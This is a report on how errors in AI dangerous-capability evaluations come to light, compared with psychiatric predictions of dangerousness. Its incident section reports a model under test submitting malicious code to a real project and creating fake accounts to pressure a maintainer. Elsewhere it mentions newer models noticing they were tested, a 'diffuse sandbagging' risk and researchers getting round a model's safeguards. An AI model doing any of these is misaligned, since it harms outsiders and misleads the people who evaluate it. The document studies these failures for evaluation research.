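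Even under ideal conditions, contraction can only show what would happen if deciders were stricter than the most lenient of them. In the example above, the calculation leaves out the ten defendants whom the lenient judge jailed, so it can't show whether any of them would have appeared for trial. The method would likewise miss false alarms about AI models that every evaluator would flag, and these shared false alarms would do the most to deprive the public of something useful.

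### When courts released people judged dangerous

Court rulings against detention have made it possible to see what happened to people whom everyone would have detained. In the best-known case, New York kept Johnnie Baxstrom in Dannemora, a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners, after his sentence ended in 1961. In February 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that the state's procedure for keeping him there had denied him the equal protection of the law. The state then had to move 967 patients from its secure hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals.

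These patients had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and the state considered them among its most dangerous. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four and a half years, in a study Steadman describes in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*. Only 20% assaulted anyone in that time, even counting attacks that caused no injury. Between 1966 and 1970, the authorities sent just 24 of the 967 back to a secure hospital.

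Most of the 967 had moved from one hospital to another, where staff could still watch them, so the low rate of violence does not show how they would have behaved in the community. Steadman and Cocozza also studied a sample of 98 patients whom the civil hospitals later released, and 14 of them behaved violently, a similar proportion. But a second set of doctors had judged those 98 fit to leave, so this sample was selected too.

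The researchers then asked whether anyone could have picked out in advance the 14 patients who became violent. The most helpful predictors were being under 50 and a score for criminal history, based on juvenile offences, earlier arrests, violent convictions and the seriousness of the original crime. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and scored at least 5 out of 15, 11 became violent, compared with only 3 of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would therefore have caught nearly 80% of the violent patients, but with 25 false alarms and 3 missed dangers. That is 28 errors, twice the 14 that would have come from releasing everyone. When the feared behaviour is rare, even a useful test can raise more false alarms than correct warnings. Which policy is better also depends on how much worse an assault is than years of needless detention.

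It is less clear how much the Baxstrom patients show about psychiatrists' judgement. A court ruling moved them as a group, and a patient can remain in a secure hospital for years through legal procedure and institutional habit, without any doctor making a new prediction. To the extent that this happened, the outcome is evidence against the detention system more than against its doctors. The patients had also aged. Someone dangerous at 30 may be much less so at 45, so the original prediction could have been right and the only mistake a failure to revise it.

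Other studies examined individual predictions. At a treatment centre in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, the psychiatrist Harry Kozol and colleagues assessed patients who were mostly convicted sex offenders. Of the patients the team recommended for release, 8% committed another violent offence, compared with 34.7% of the 49 whom a court released against the team's advice. Taken at face value, the team could tell the two groups apart, although nearly two thirds of the released patients it considered dangerous committed no further recorded violent offence. Steadman doubts the comparison because some of the recommended patients had been free for only 5 to 11 months by the end of the study, against 18 to 24 months for some of the others, and so had less time to reoffend. Kozol's team did not report how long most patients in each group had been free.

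Psychiatrists did worse in Steadman and Cocozza's study of New York defendants who were accused of serious crimes but unfit to stand trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had examined each defendant and judged some dangerous and others not. Both groups first went to secure hospitals, but many members of each eventually returned to the community, so the researchers could compare their outcomes. Over three years, police arrested 13 of the 96 released defendants in the "dangerous" group (14%) for a violent crime, and 11 of 70 in the other group (16%). The "dangerous" group had been slightly more violent during the first hospital stay (42% against 36%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The results give little support to even the modest assumption that the people these psychiatrists flagged were more dangerous than those they cleared. The arrest figures still leave out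 defendants who had not been released, who may have been the most dangerous.

A legal challenge to New York's juvenile detention law led to a similar test of judges. The law let a judge detain a young person before trial because they might otherwise commit a crime. According to the text of *Schall v. Martin* on FindLaw, a federal district court struck down the law and ordered the release of the young people who had brought the case. An appeal court agreed, noting that the vast majority of juveniles held under the law either had their cases dismissed or went free after the court decided them. It concluded that the law served to punish rather than to prevent crime. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1984 and upheld the law.

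Meanwhile, judges had predicted that certain juveniles were dangerous, but because of the litigation they could not detain all of them. Fagan and Guggenheim (1996) used this as a natural experiment in *Preventive Detention and the Judicial Prediction of Dangerousness for Juveniles*. These juveniles were rearrested more often than a comparison group, so the predictions had some value, but most were not rearrested. Arrests are an imperfect measure in both directions, since some crimes go unnoticed and police may watch a youth more closely after a judge has called him dangerous.

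These studies disagree about how much skill the predictors had, but they agree that most of the people judged dangerous did not go on to do the feared thing, as far as researchers could tell. They also share an origin, since most of the data on the accuracy of such predictions came from patients whom courts had released against psychiatric advice, as Steadman (1980) observes in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*. Without those rulings, the hospitals would have kept detaining people without learning whether the predictions were right. In the earlier paper, Steadman writes that "the record of psychiatric overprediction is practically unblemished", and gives two reasons. Detained patients have little opportunity to prove a prediction wrong. Missed dangers are also rare, because few mentally ill people are violent, whether or not anyone has called them dangerous.

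When mistakes in the other direction did occur, people noticed them quickly. In 1973 police in Albany County, New York, arrested a man for a fatal stabbing less than a month after a judge had reluctantly released him on condition that he continue psychiatric care. They arrested another man for beating his partner to death about a year after he left a state hospital. The local newspaper cited these cases, along with a suicide and a courtroom outburst, four people in all, when it questioned whether the people running the state's mental health services were qualified. It could not have written a similar story about four patients who were still locked up and would have hurt nobody, because no one could identify them.

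These studies are relevant to AI evaluation because they show that a high rate of false alarms could persist for years until an outside authority forced a test. AI evaluation has had no ruling like *Baxstrom*, and its nearest equivalent is a company deciding to release a model it had withheld. The false alarm rates in the studies don't indicate how often AI evaluators are wrong, because predicting what a patient will do has little in common with measuring what a model can do.

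### Retests in the laboratory and harm that nobody traces

AI developers have an advantage over hospitals because they can test a model without releasing it. Heron's makers can copy Heron as often as they like, run it on isolated machines, and repeat the tests two years later with better tools. Doctors had no comparable way to find out how Baxstrom would behave if released. A claim about what a withheld model can do therefore remains testable for as long as the company keeps the model.

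Retests would narrow the bounds. Suppose A's staff retest their 25 withheld models with much stronger elicitation, and 6 still cannot enter any realistic hospital network. A model's failure to break in is weaker evidence than a success, but if the staff accept these results, at most 19 of the withheld models are dangerous. The possible share of dangerous models among all 100 then narrows from 5–30% to 5–24%.

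The claims about the other 19 models are harder to check. A retest might confirm the claim about a model's capability, but the claim about its risk also depends on conditions after release, which a laboratory can only imitate. More tests therefore can't show what would have happened if the company had released the model.

Outcomes are harder to observe for released models than for released defendants. A court always knows when a defendant fails to appear, but a hospital that loses its files to a ransom gang may never learn whether the gang used an AI model, or which one. Even researchers who follow people closely can miss outcomes. Of the 14 Baxstrom patients who were violent in the community, police arrested only 7. The other 7 went back to hospital, and Steadman and Cocozza found them only because they also read the hospital files. A study based on violent arrests alone would have missed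 those 7, while one based on all arrests would have counted nonviolent offences too, because half of the convictions that followed were for offences such as public drunkenness and vagrancy.

The chance of exposure is the probability that an error, once made, is discovered and traced to the evaluator. If it is *q* for missed dangers, the harm that becomes visible is *q* times the harm that exists:

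P(harm seen | R=1) = q × P(Y=1 | R=1)

A's single visible failure fits 2 missed dangers if *q* is one in two, 5 if it is one in five, and 10 if it is one in ten. A's staff do not know *q*, so they cannot tell which number is closest. *q* could rise if hospitals reported attacks to a central body, investigators kept the gangs' software, and developers searched their logs for conversations that match a known attack. These steps would not help to find a false alarm about a withheld model, because there are no attacks to report and no conversations to search.

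Better tracing of incidents would therefore make the comparison between A and B more misleading. If investigators traced every harm to its source, 5 of A's 15 errors would be visible instead of 1, but still none of B's 40.

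## How missed dangers come to light

An evaluator who clears a model is judging that it can't do something, or can't do it often enough to matter. A single success can prove that judgement wrong, but it takes a great many failures to show even that a model succeeds very rarely.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose Heron succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators who see *n* failures can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely:

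(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or approximately p > 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 failures and no successes, the upper bound on Heron's success rate is 3/300, or 1%.

Even a 1% rate can be dangerous because attackers can try many times. The last column of the table gives the chance that a gang making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once if Heron's true rate were at the upper bound.

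| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To be confident that the gang has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluators need about 58 failed attempts of their own for every attempt the gang can make.

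*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be worrying, assumes that the model reaches it, and rejects this assumption only if the results would then be very unlikely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported that a capability was absent after too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

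Small tests also make it hard to clear a harmless model. If a 1% success rate is worrying, a model passes a test of 300 attempts only if it never succeeds. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would pass only 55% of the time. Allowing one success raises the number of attempts needed to 473. Testing for several dangers also raises it, because each extra test is another chance to clear the model wrongly. With four dangers and a simple correction that divides the permitted 5% error among them, evaluators need 437 attempts without a success on each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also suggest checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

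These figures apply only to the set-up the evaluators used. If a time limit stops Heron before it can finish a break-in, every attempt will fail, whether there are 300 or 3,000. More trials tighten the bound but don't show what Heron could do with more time. The attempts may also not be independent, since 300 attempts on one practice network may all fail because of the same missing tool.

Research papers often leave out such conditions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Most of these papers are not about dangerous capabilities,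 and *Frontier Lag* did not repeat the tests to see which conclusions would change. It does show how small handicaps can multiply. If nine parts of a set-up each independently preserved 90% of a model's performance, only 39% would remain.

### Stronger tests

The cheapest way to find a missed danger is to retest the model with more effort. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests that let models work for much longer than usual. Evaluators usually stop a model after a fixed number of steps or tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), which keeps tests affordable and comparable. Until recently this limit made little difference, because most models soon got stuck anyway.

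AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how the institute and the security company Irregular each tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the history of an attempt so the model could keep track of it.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could put it over a danger threshold.

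These longer attempts cost AISI about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, 300 attempts at one task would cost $3,000, which is little for a company training frontier models, though a full evaluation includes many tasks. AISI ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them.

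AISI then extended the work to other fields in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On mathematical and academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. In hacking, the latest models' scores were higher still at 100 million tokens or more. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

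In hacking and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A low token budget therefore cuts off the longest, hardest tasks first, and these may matter most for safety. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

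The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures progress by the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's releases, it grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. That difference would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months, so an evaluator who relied on the smaller budget would underestimate the next model as well as the present one.

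Longer attempts don't help if none of the test's tasks are hard enough. METR, which also measures models by the length of task they can complete, gives no precise estimates above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass that mark. Computing also gets cheaper, so an attack that costs too much when a company clears a model may become affordable while the model is still on sale.

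Another way to strengthen a test is to let other people try it. On one hacking test, the best published result for OpenAI's GPT-4o was about 40% until another group spent five weeks on it and reached 92% with the same model (Petrov and Volkov, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, 2025). In March 2025 Petrov and Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking competitions against people.

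For the first competition, Palisade chose 20 puzzles and expected AI to solve about half of them, based on its own agent's earlier performance. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four came from an individual who had spent 17 hours preparing it, and another was Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding product, with a suitable prompt. The prize pool was $7,500.

About two thirds of the 62 puzzles in the second competition required an agent to connect to other machines. Palisade had not designed its software for this, and its best agent solved 5 puzzles, while an outside team's agent solved 20. If Palisade had been the only evaluator, it would have reported a quarter of what another team could get AI to do that same week. But an evaluator can't count on the right people entering. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in offensive hacking to the first competition, and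 none accepted, although another entered without an invitation.

These studies corrected estimates of what models could do in puzzles and simulations, but they did not show that any company had released a dangerous model.

### Audits by the company and by outsiders

Retesting a model cannot reveal a fault in the filters around it. Anthropic found such a fault in its own systems in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic therefore revised its February verdict on chemical and biological weapons of known types. It still rated the risk no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on a personal blog. The company had overestimated its protection,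 whether or not it had judged its models' abilities correctly.

The same August report contained a claim that an outside evaluator later disputed. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and that AI plausibly be the cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company said publicly in August that AI made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

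Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

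In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR needed unusual access to reach this conclusion. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of Anthropic's training, and let METR interview its researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could still have explained the recent gains as a single jump. The unreleased models' scores made that explanation much harder to defend.

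The correction is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team settled on about twice the earlier pace for October 2026 and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers cannot check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

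On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that its August assessment had been wrong.

Outside reviewers do not always see this much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Such reviewers can find a weak argument, but they can't discover that the company left out an important measurement. A weak argument can still be a useful warning. In May, for example, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support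 its verdict on automated research and had overlooked a possible acceleration.

### An incident during a test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model access to the internet and turned off its safeguards against hacking. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that no harm had resulted.

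Investigators then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved this way. The model attacked just as often when the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the investigators asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. It is therefore unlikely that the model simply mistook the target for part of the exercise or failed to recognize the harm, although it may not have believed what the institute told it about the target.

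Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing tests better and might not carry over to real use. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Earlier assessments of the behaviour of Anthropic's models had been more reassuring. In February the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low", and in August raised this to "low", as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low and that severe misalignment across all situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledged that misalignment confined to certain situations might be harder to find and more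 harmful than the company expected.

The July incident is more an example of that last concern than evidence against the rating. Anthropic was judging the likelihood of a catastrophe, and an attack on one software project falls far short of that. But the incident showed that the model would attack an outsider when it had the means and no safeguard stopped it. A test of hacking skill alone would not have revealed this, because such tests measure whether a model can attack a target and usually instruct it to do so.

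The institute could investigate the incident unusually well because it was running the test. It knew which model was responsible and what instructions the model had received, and it could recreate the situation with small changes. Police investigating a criminal attack would rarely have any of these advantages.

### Harm after release

A danger that no test detects may come to light only when it seriously harms the public. Suppose the evaluators wrongly clear Heron, and the company sells it for two years. Each year there is a 20% chance that a gang uses Heron to break into a hospital, and a 25% chance that investigators trace any such break-in to the model. Over the two years, the chance of at least one break-in is 36%, but the chance that anyone discovers the mistake is only about 10%.

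Tracing the harm is difficult because attackers have reason to hide their methods, and the damage may look the same whether or not they used AI. If a gang runs a copy of a model on its own computers, no company has a record of the conversations. A gang may also combine several models with stolen passwords and ordinary hacking software. Even with complete records, investigators would have to judge whether the gang could have broken in without Heron.

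Biological attacks could be even harder to trace. An outbreak may look natural at first, and health authorities would have to establish that someone caused it before the police could look for a culprit and then find out which AI model that person had consulted.

Delay makes the discovery of a missed danger less useful. If a company releases four models a year and investigators take eighteen months to trace an attack to one of them, the same faulty test may have cleared six more models in the meantime. The evaluators may also have replaced the test by then, and they will find it hard to tell whether the new one has the same fault.

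Some harms may never involve a single event that anyone could investigate. Anthropic's August report includes a danger called diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms across much of its work. A company that relied on such a model for safety research might get slightly worse results for years and attribute them to the difficulty of the research.

If an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to compare the outcome with the evaluators' verdict. People looking back will always count zero such disasters, whether the risk each year was one in a million or one in ten. Their survival is therefore poor evidence that the evaluators were right. A smaller catastrophe could also leave its cause unknown if it destroyed the relevant computer records or disabled the agencies that would normally investigate.

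### How many missed dangers the known cases could represent

None of the corrections described above began with serious harm to the public. Most are about AI capabilities, such as how many hacking tasks a model can complete or how much AI speeds up research. The others are about a gap in Anthropic's filters and the conduct of Claude Mythos 5 during a test. Missed dangers may rarely cause harm, or they may have caused harm that nobody has traced back to them.

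The number of corrections is a poor guide to the number of missed dangers. It may be too high because some underestimated models were harmless, as Stein-Perlman thought of the Meta model whose hacking scores rose when outsiders repeated the company's tests. It may also be too low because nobody retests most models each time tools improve or computing budgets grow.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Evaluators could estimate the number of missed dangers in a similar way by asking two teams to search the same released models. Suppose each team finds three, and two are on both lists. The first team has found two thirds of the dangers on the second team's list, so it has probably found about two thirds of all the missed dangers. That suggests a total of four or five, of which the teams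 have found four between them.

This works only if the two teams search independently. If both use the same small token budget, they will tend to find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones. Both lists might then contain the same three dangers, and the estimated number remaining would be zero. The public cases from 2025 and 2026 do not allow even a rough estimate of this kind, because different groups examined different models for different errors.

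The corrections above probably represent a larger share of the missed dangers in hacking than in biology. A hacking test takes hours, costs a few dollars and usually gives a clear result, so outsiders can repeat it with better tools. In biology, a convincing test may require a long laboratory trial, which few outsiders could repeat. Only one of the corrections involved biological weapons. It concerned filters that were switched off, and the company could discover that without learning anything new about what its models could help people make.

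## How false alarms come to light, and why few do

The surest way to test a verdict that a model is dangerous is to release the model, but a company that believes its own warning won't do that. A few such verdicts were tested in some way between 2019 and 2026, though every test was flawed.

### GPT-2 and the evidence from a later release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model's size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI described the decision to withhold the full model as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It published larger versions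 in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI spent those nine months looking for misuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out. The discussions had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted their interest. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

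By then the company had partly withdrawn its warning. Solaiman and colleagues came close to admitting a false alarm about risk when they wrote that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". The claim about capability had more support. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

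The lack of visible misuse was weak evidence that the full model was harmless. OpenAI did not release that model publicly until the day of its November statement, so its observations came mostly from smaller versions. It was also watching the attackers who were easiest to see. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state-backed groups and sophisticated criminals are hard to monitor, and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

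Searching for GPT-2's output would not have helped much. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote one in 1,000 posts on a forum, and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the posts by people. In 100,000 posts, it would flag 95 by GPT-2 and 4,995 by people, so GPT-2 would have written fewer than one in 50 of the flagged posts.

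If OpenAI had a one-in-five chance of noticing a real disinformation campaign, it would see nothing 80% of the time when a campaign existed and 100% of the time when none did. Seeing nothing would then favour "no campaign" by only 1.25 to 1.

Better evidence came six months later, by which time anyone could download the full GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the successor model GPT-3, reported that the company had still found no successful misuse of language models by attackers of low or middling skill. Professional threat analysts had also seen no discernible change in how state-backed groups operated. But OpenAI was still relying largely on public forums, and it warned that misuse could increase with more reliable models.

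OpenAI also chose when to release the model, whereas a court forced New York to move the Baxstrom patients whatever their doctors thought. A company that releases a withheld model only after it stops worrying about it will tend to expose false alarms and leave the doubtful cases untested. Competition also influenced the timing. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and students had published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer keep the technology from motivated attackers.

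A test like this is acceptable only when society can tolerate the feared harm, as it could have with more spam but could not with a pandemic.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its replications

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from the public. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier reports that roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, received access so they could fix important software before attackers found the flaws. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing. The model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

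Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but that outsiders could not judge its decision because the company had published impressive successes without saying how often the model reported flaws in sound code. If a model reports a few real flaws among thousands of mistaken ones, skilled people still have to sort them, so the model is less useful to an unskilled attacker.

The security company Aisle published a challenge within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder Stanislav Fort describes how the company showed code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased to small, cheap models, many of them free to download. One of the flaws was a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an intruder complete control of a machine. Aisle gave eight models the faulty function, told them that it processed data from the network,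 and pointed out which value came from the sender. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

The models did less well on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One small model identified the full chain of errors and proposed essentially the right fix. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

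Finding a flaw is much easier when someone has already picked out the function that contains it. Software projects often have hundreds of thousands of files, and Mythos had to find the relevant code itself. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Aisle's test to looking for a needle among a few straws instead of in a haystack.

After a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the repaired code, Aisle ran a second experiment, giving six models both versions three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one of the six was right every time on both versions. At these rates, a model checking a program with 10,000 functions, five of them faulty, would report the five real flaws and about 6,660 false ones.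 The false alarm rate on ordinary code may well be lower, since repaired code closely resembles the faulty version and Aisle's instructions encouraged the models to look for problems.

Building an attack is a further step after finding a flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares a software flaw to a weakness in the design of a padlock, and an exploit to the lockpick that takes advantage of it. Aisle's small models could discuss in general terms how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after the company told them which of the system's defences were missing. But the attack code was too long for the space available, and none of the models thought of Mythos's solution, which was to deliver the code in 15 pieces. Several suggested other solutions, which Aisle did not test.

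Fort accepts that the experiments do not show small models discovering and exploiting such a flaw on their own. He argues that the expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model, and Aisle sells such a system. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he reports that Aisle found six previously unknown flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after a Mythos scan had found one. This is stronger evidence than the experiments with isolated code, because Aisle's system had to search for the flaws itself. But it shows what specialists can do with existing models. If the fear is that Mythos would give non-specialists the same power, Aisle's success does not settle whether the fear was justified.

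Existing models clearly could do some of the work of finding flaws. The security expert Phil Venables observed in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that companies without access to Mythos could run ordinary models on their own code and still find an alarming number of flaws. Attackers could do the same. The replications therefore weaken the claim that only Mythos could find such flaws, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that they do not cast doubt on the model's overall performance.

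AISI measured that performance directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over all of AISI's 20-hour simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

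These results support the claim about capability but are weaker evidence about risk, because the network had no staff defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Other models were not far behind. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that AISI had estimated in February that AI hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded this trend. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) adds that a newer version of Mythos did better than GPT-5.5. It took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 attempts it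 also solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve.

If attackers can already use an equally capable rival, withholding Mythos protects the public very little. But Anthropic could still be right that Mythos is dangerous, because both models might be. A rival with similar scores is evidence of a false alarm only if people use it widely, without stronger safeguards, and no detectable serious harm follows.

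### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) calls Fable 5 the first Mythos-class model that ordinary users could try. Its release seemed likely to test April's warning, but the model was available for only three days.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several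 software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the company notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* says Fable 5 returned on 1 July. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for release to US organisations.

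The government's order was also a judgment that the model was dangerous, and the events of June do little to show whether that judgment was right. The original Fable 5 was in public use for only three days. Even if it had a 50% chance of causing a serious attack within a year, the chance of no such attack in those three days would be more than 99%. The model that returned in July had a different filter, so its record cannot show what the original would have done.

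Testers could learn more by giving the Amazon researchers' requests to models that were already on sale. If those models produced equally useful attack code, the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards would have added little to the danger, and the order would look like a false alarm. If they couldn't, the government's concern would be easier to defend.

The April verdict on Mythos Preview is even harder to check against later events. By June, Glasswing's members had had two months to repair their software, and Anthropic had added safeguards. Repairs and safeguards both reduce the harm a dangerous model would do, which makes it look more like a harmless one.

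Suppose an unprotected release in April would have had a 30% chance of leading to a serious attack within a year if the warning was right, and a 1% chance if it was a false alarm. Suppose also that filters remove 90% of the risk and repairs remove half of what is left. The last column shows how strongly a year without an attack would count as evidence that the warning was a false alarm.

| How the company releases the model | Chance of an attack if the warning was right | Chance of an attack if it was a false alarm | Evidence from a quiet year |
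|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, in April | 30% | 1% | 1.41 to 1 |
| With filters | 3% | 0.1% | 1.03 to 1 |
| With filters, after repairs | 1.5% | 0.05% | 1.01 to 1 |

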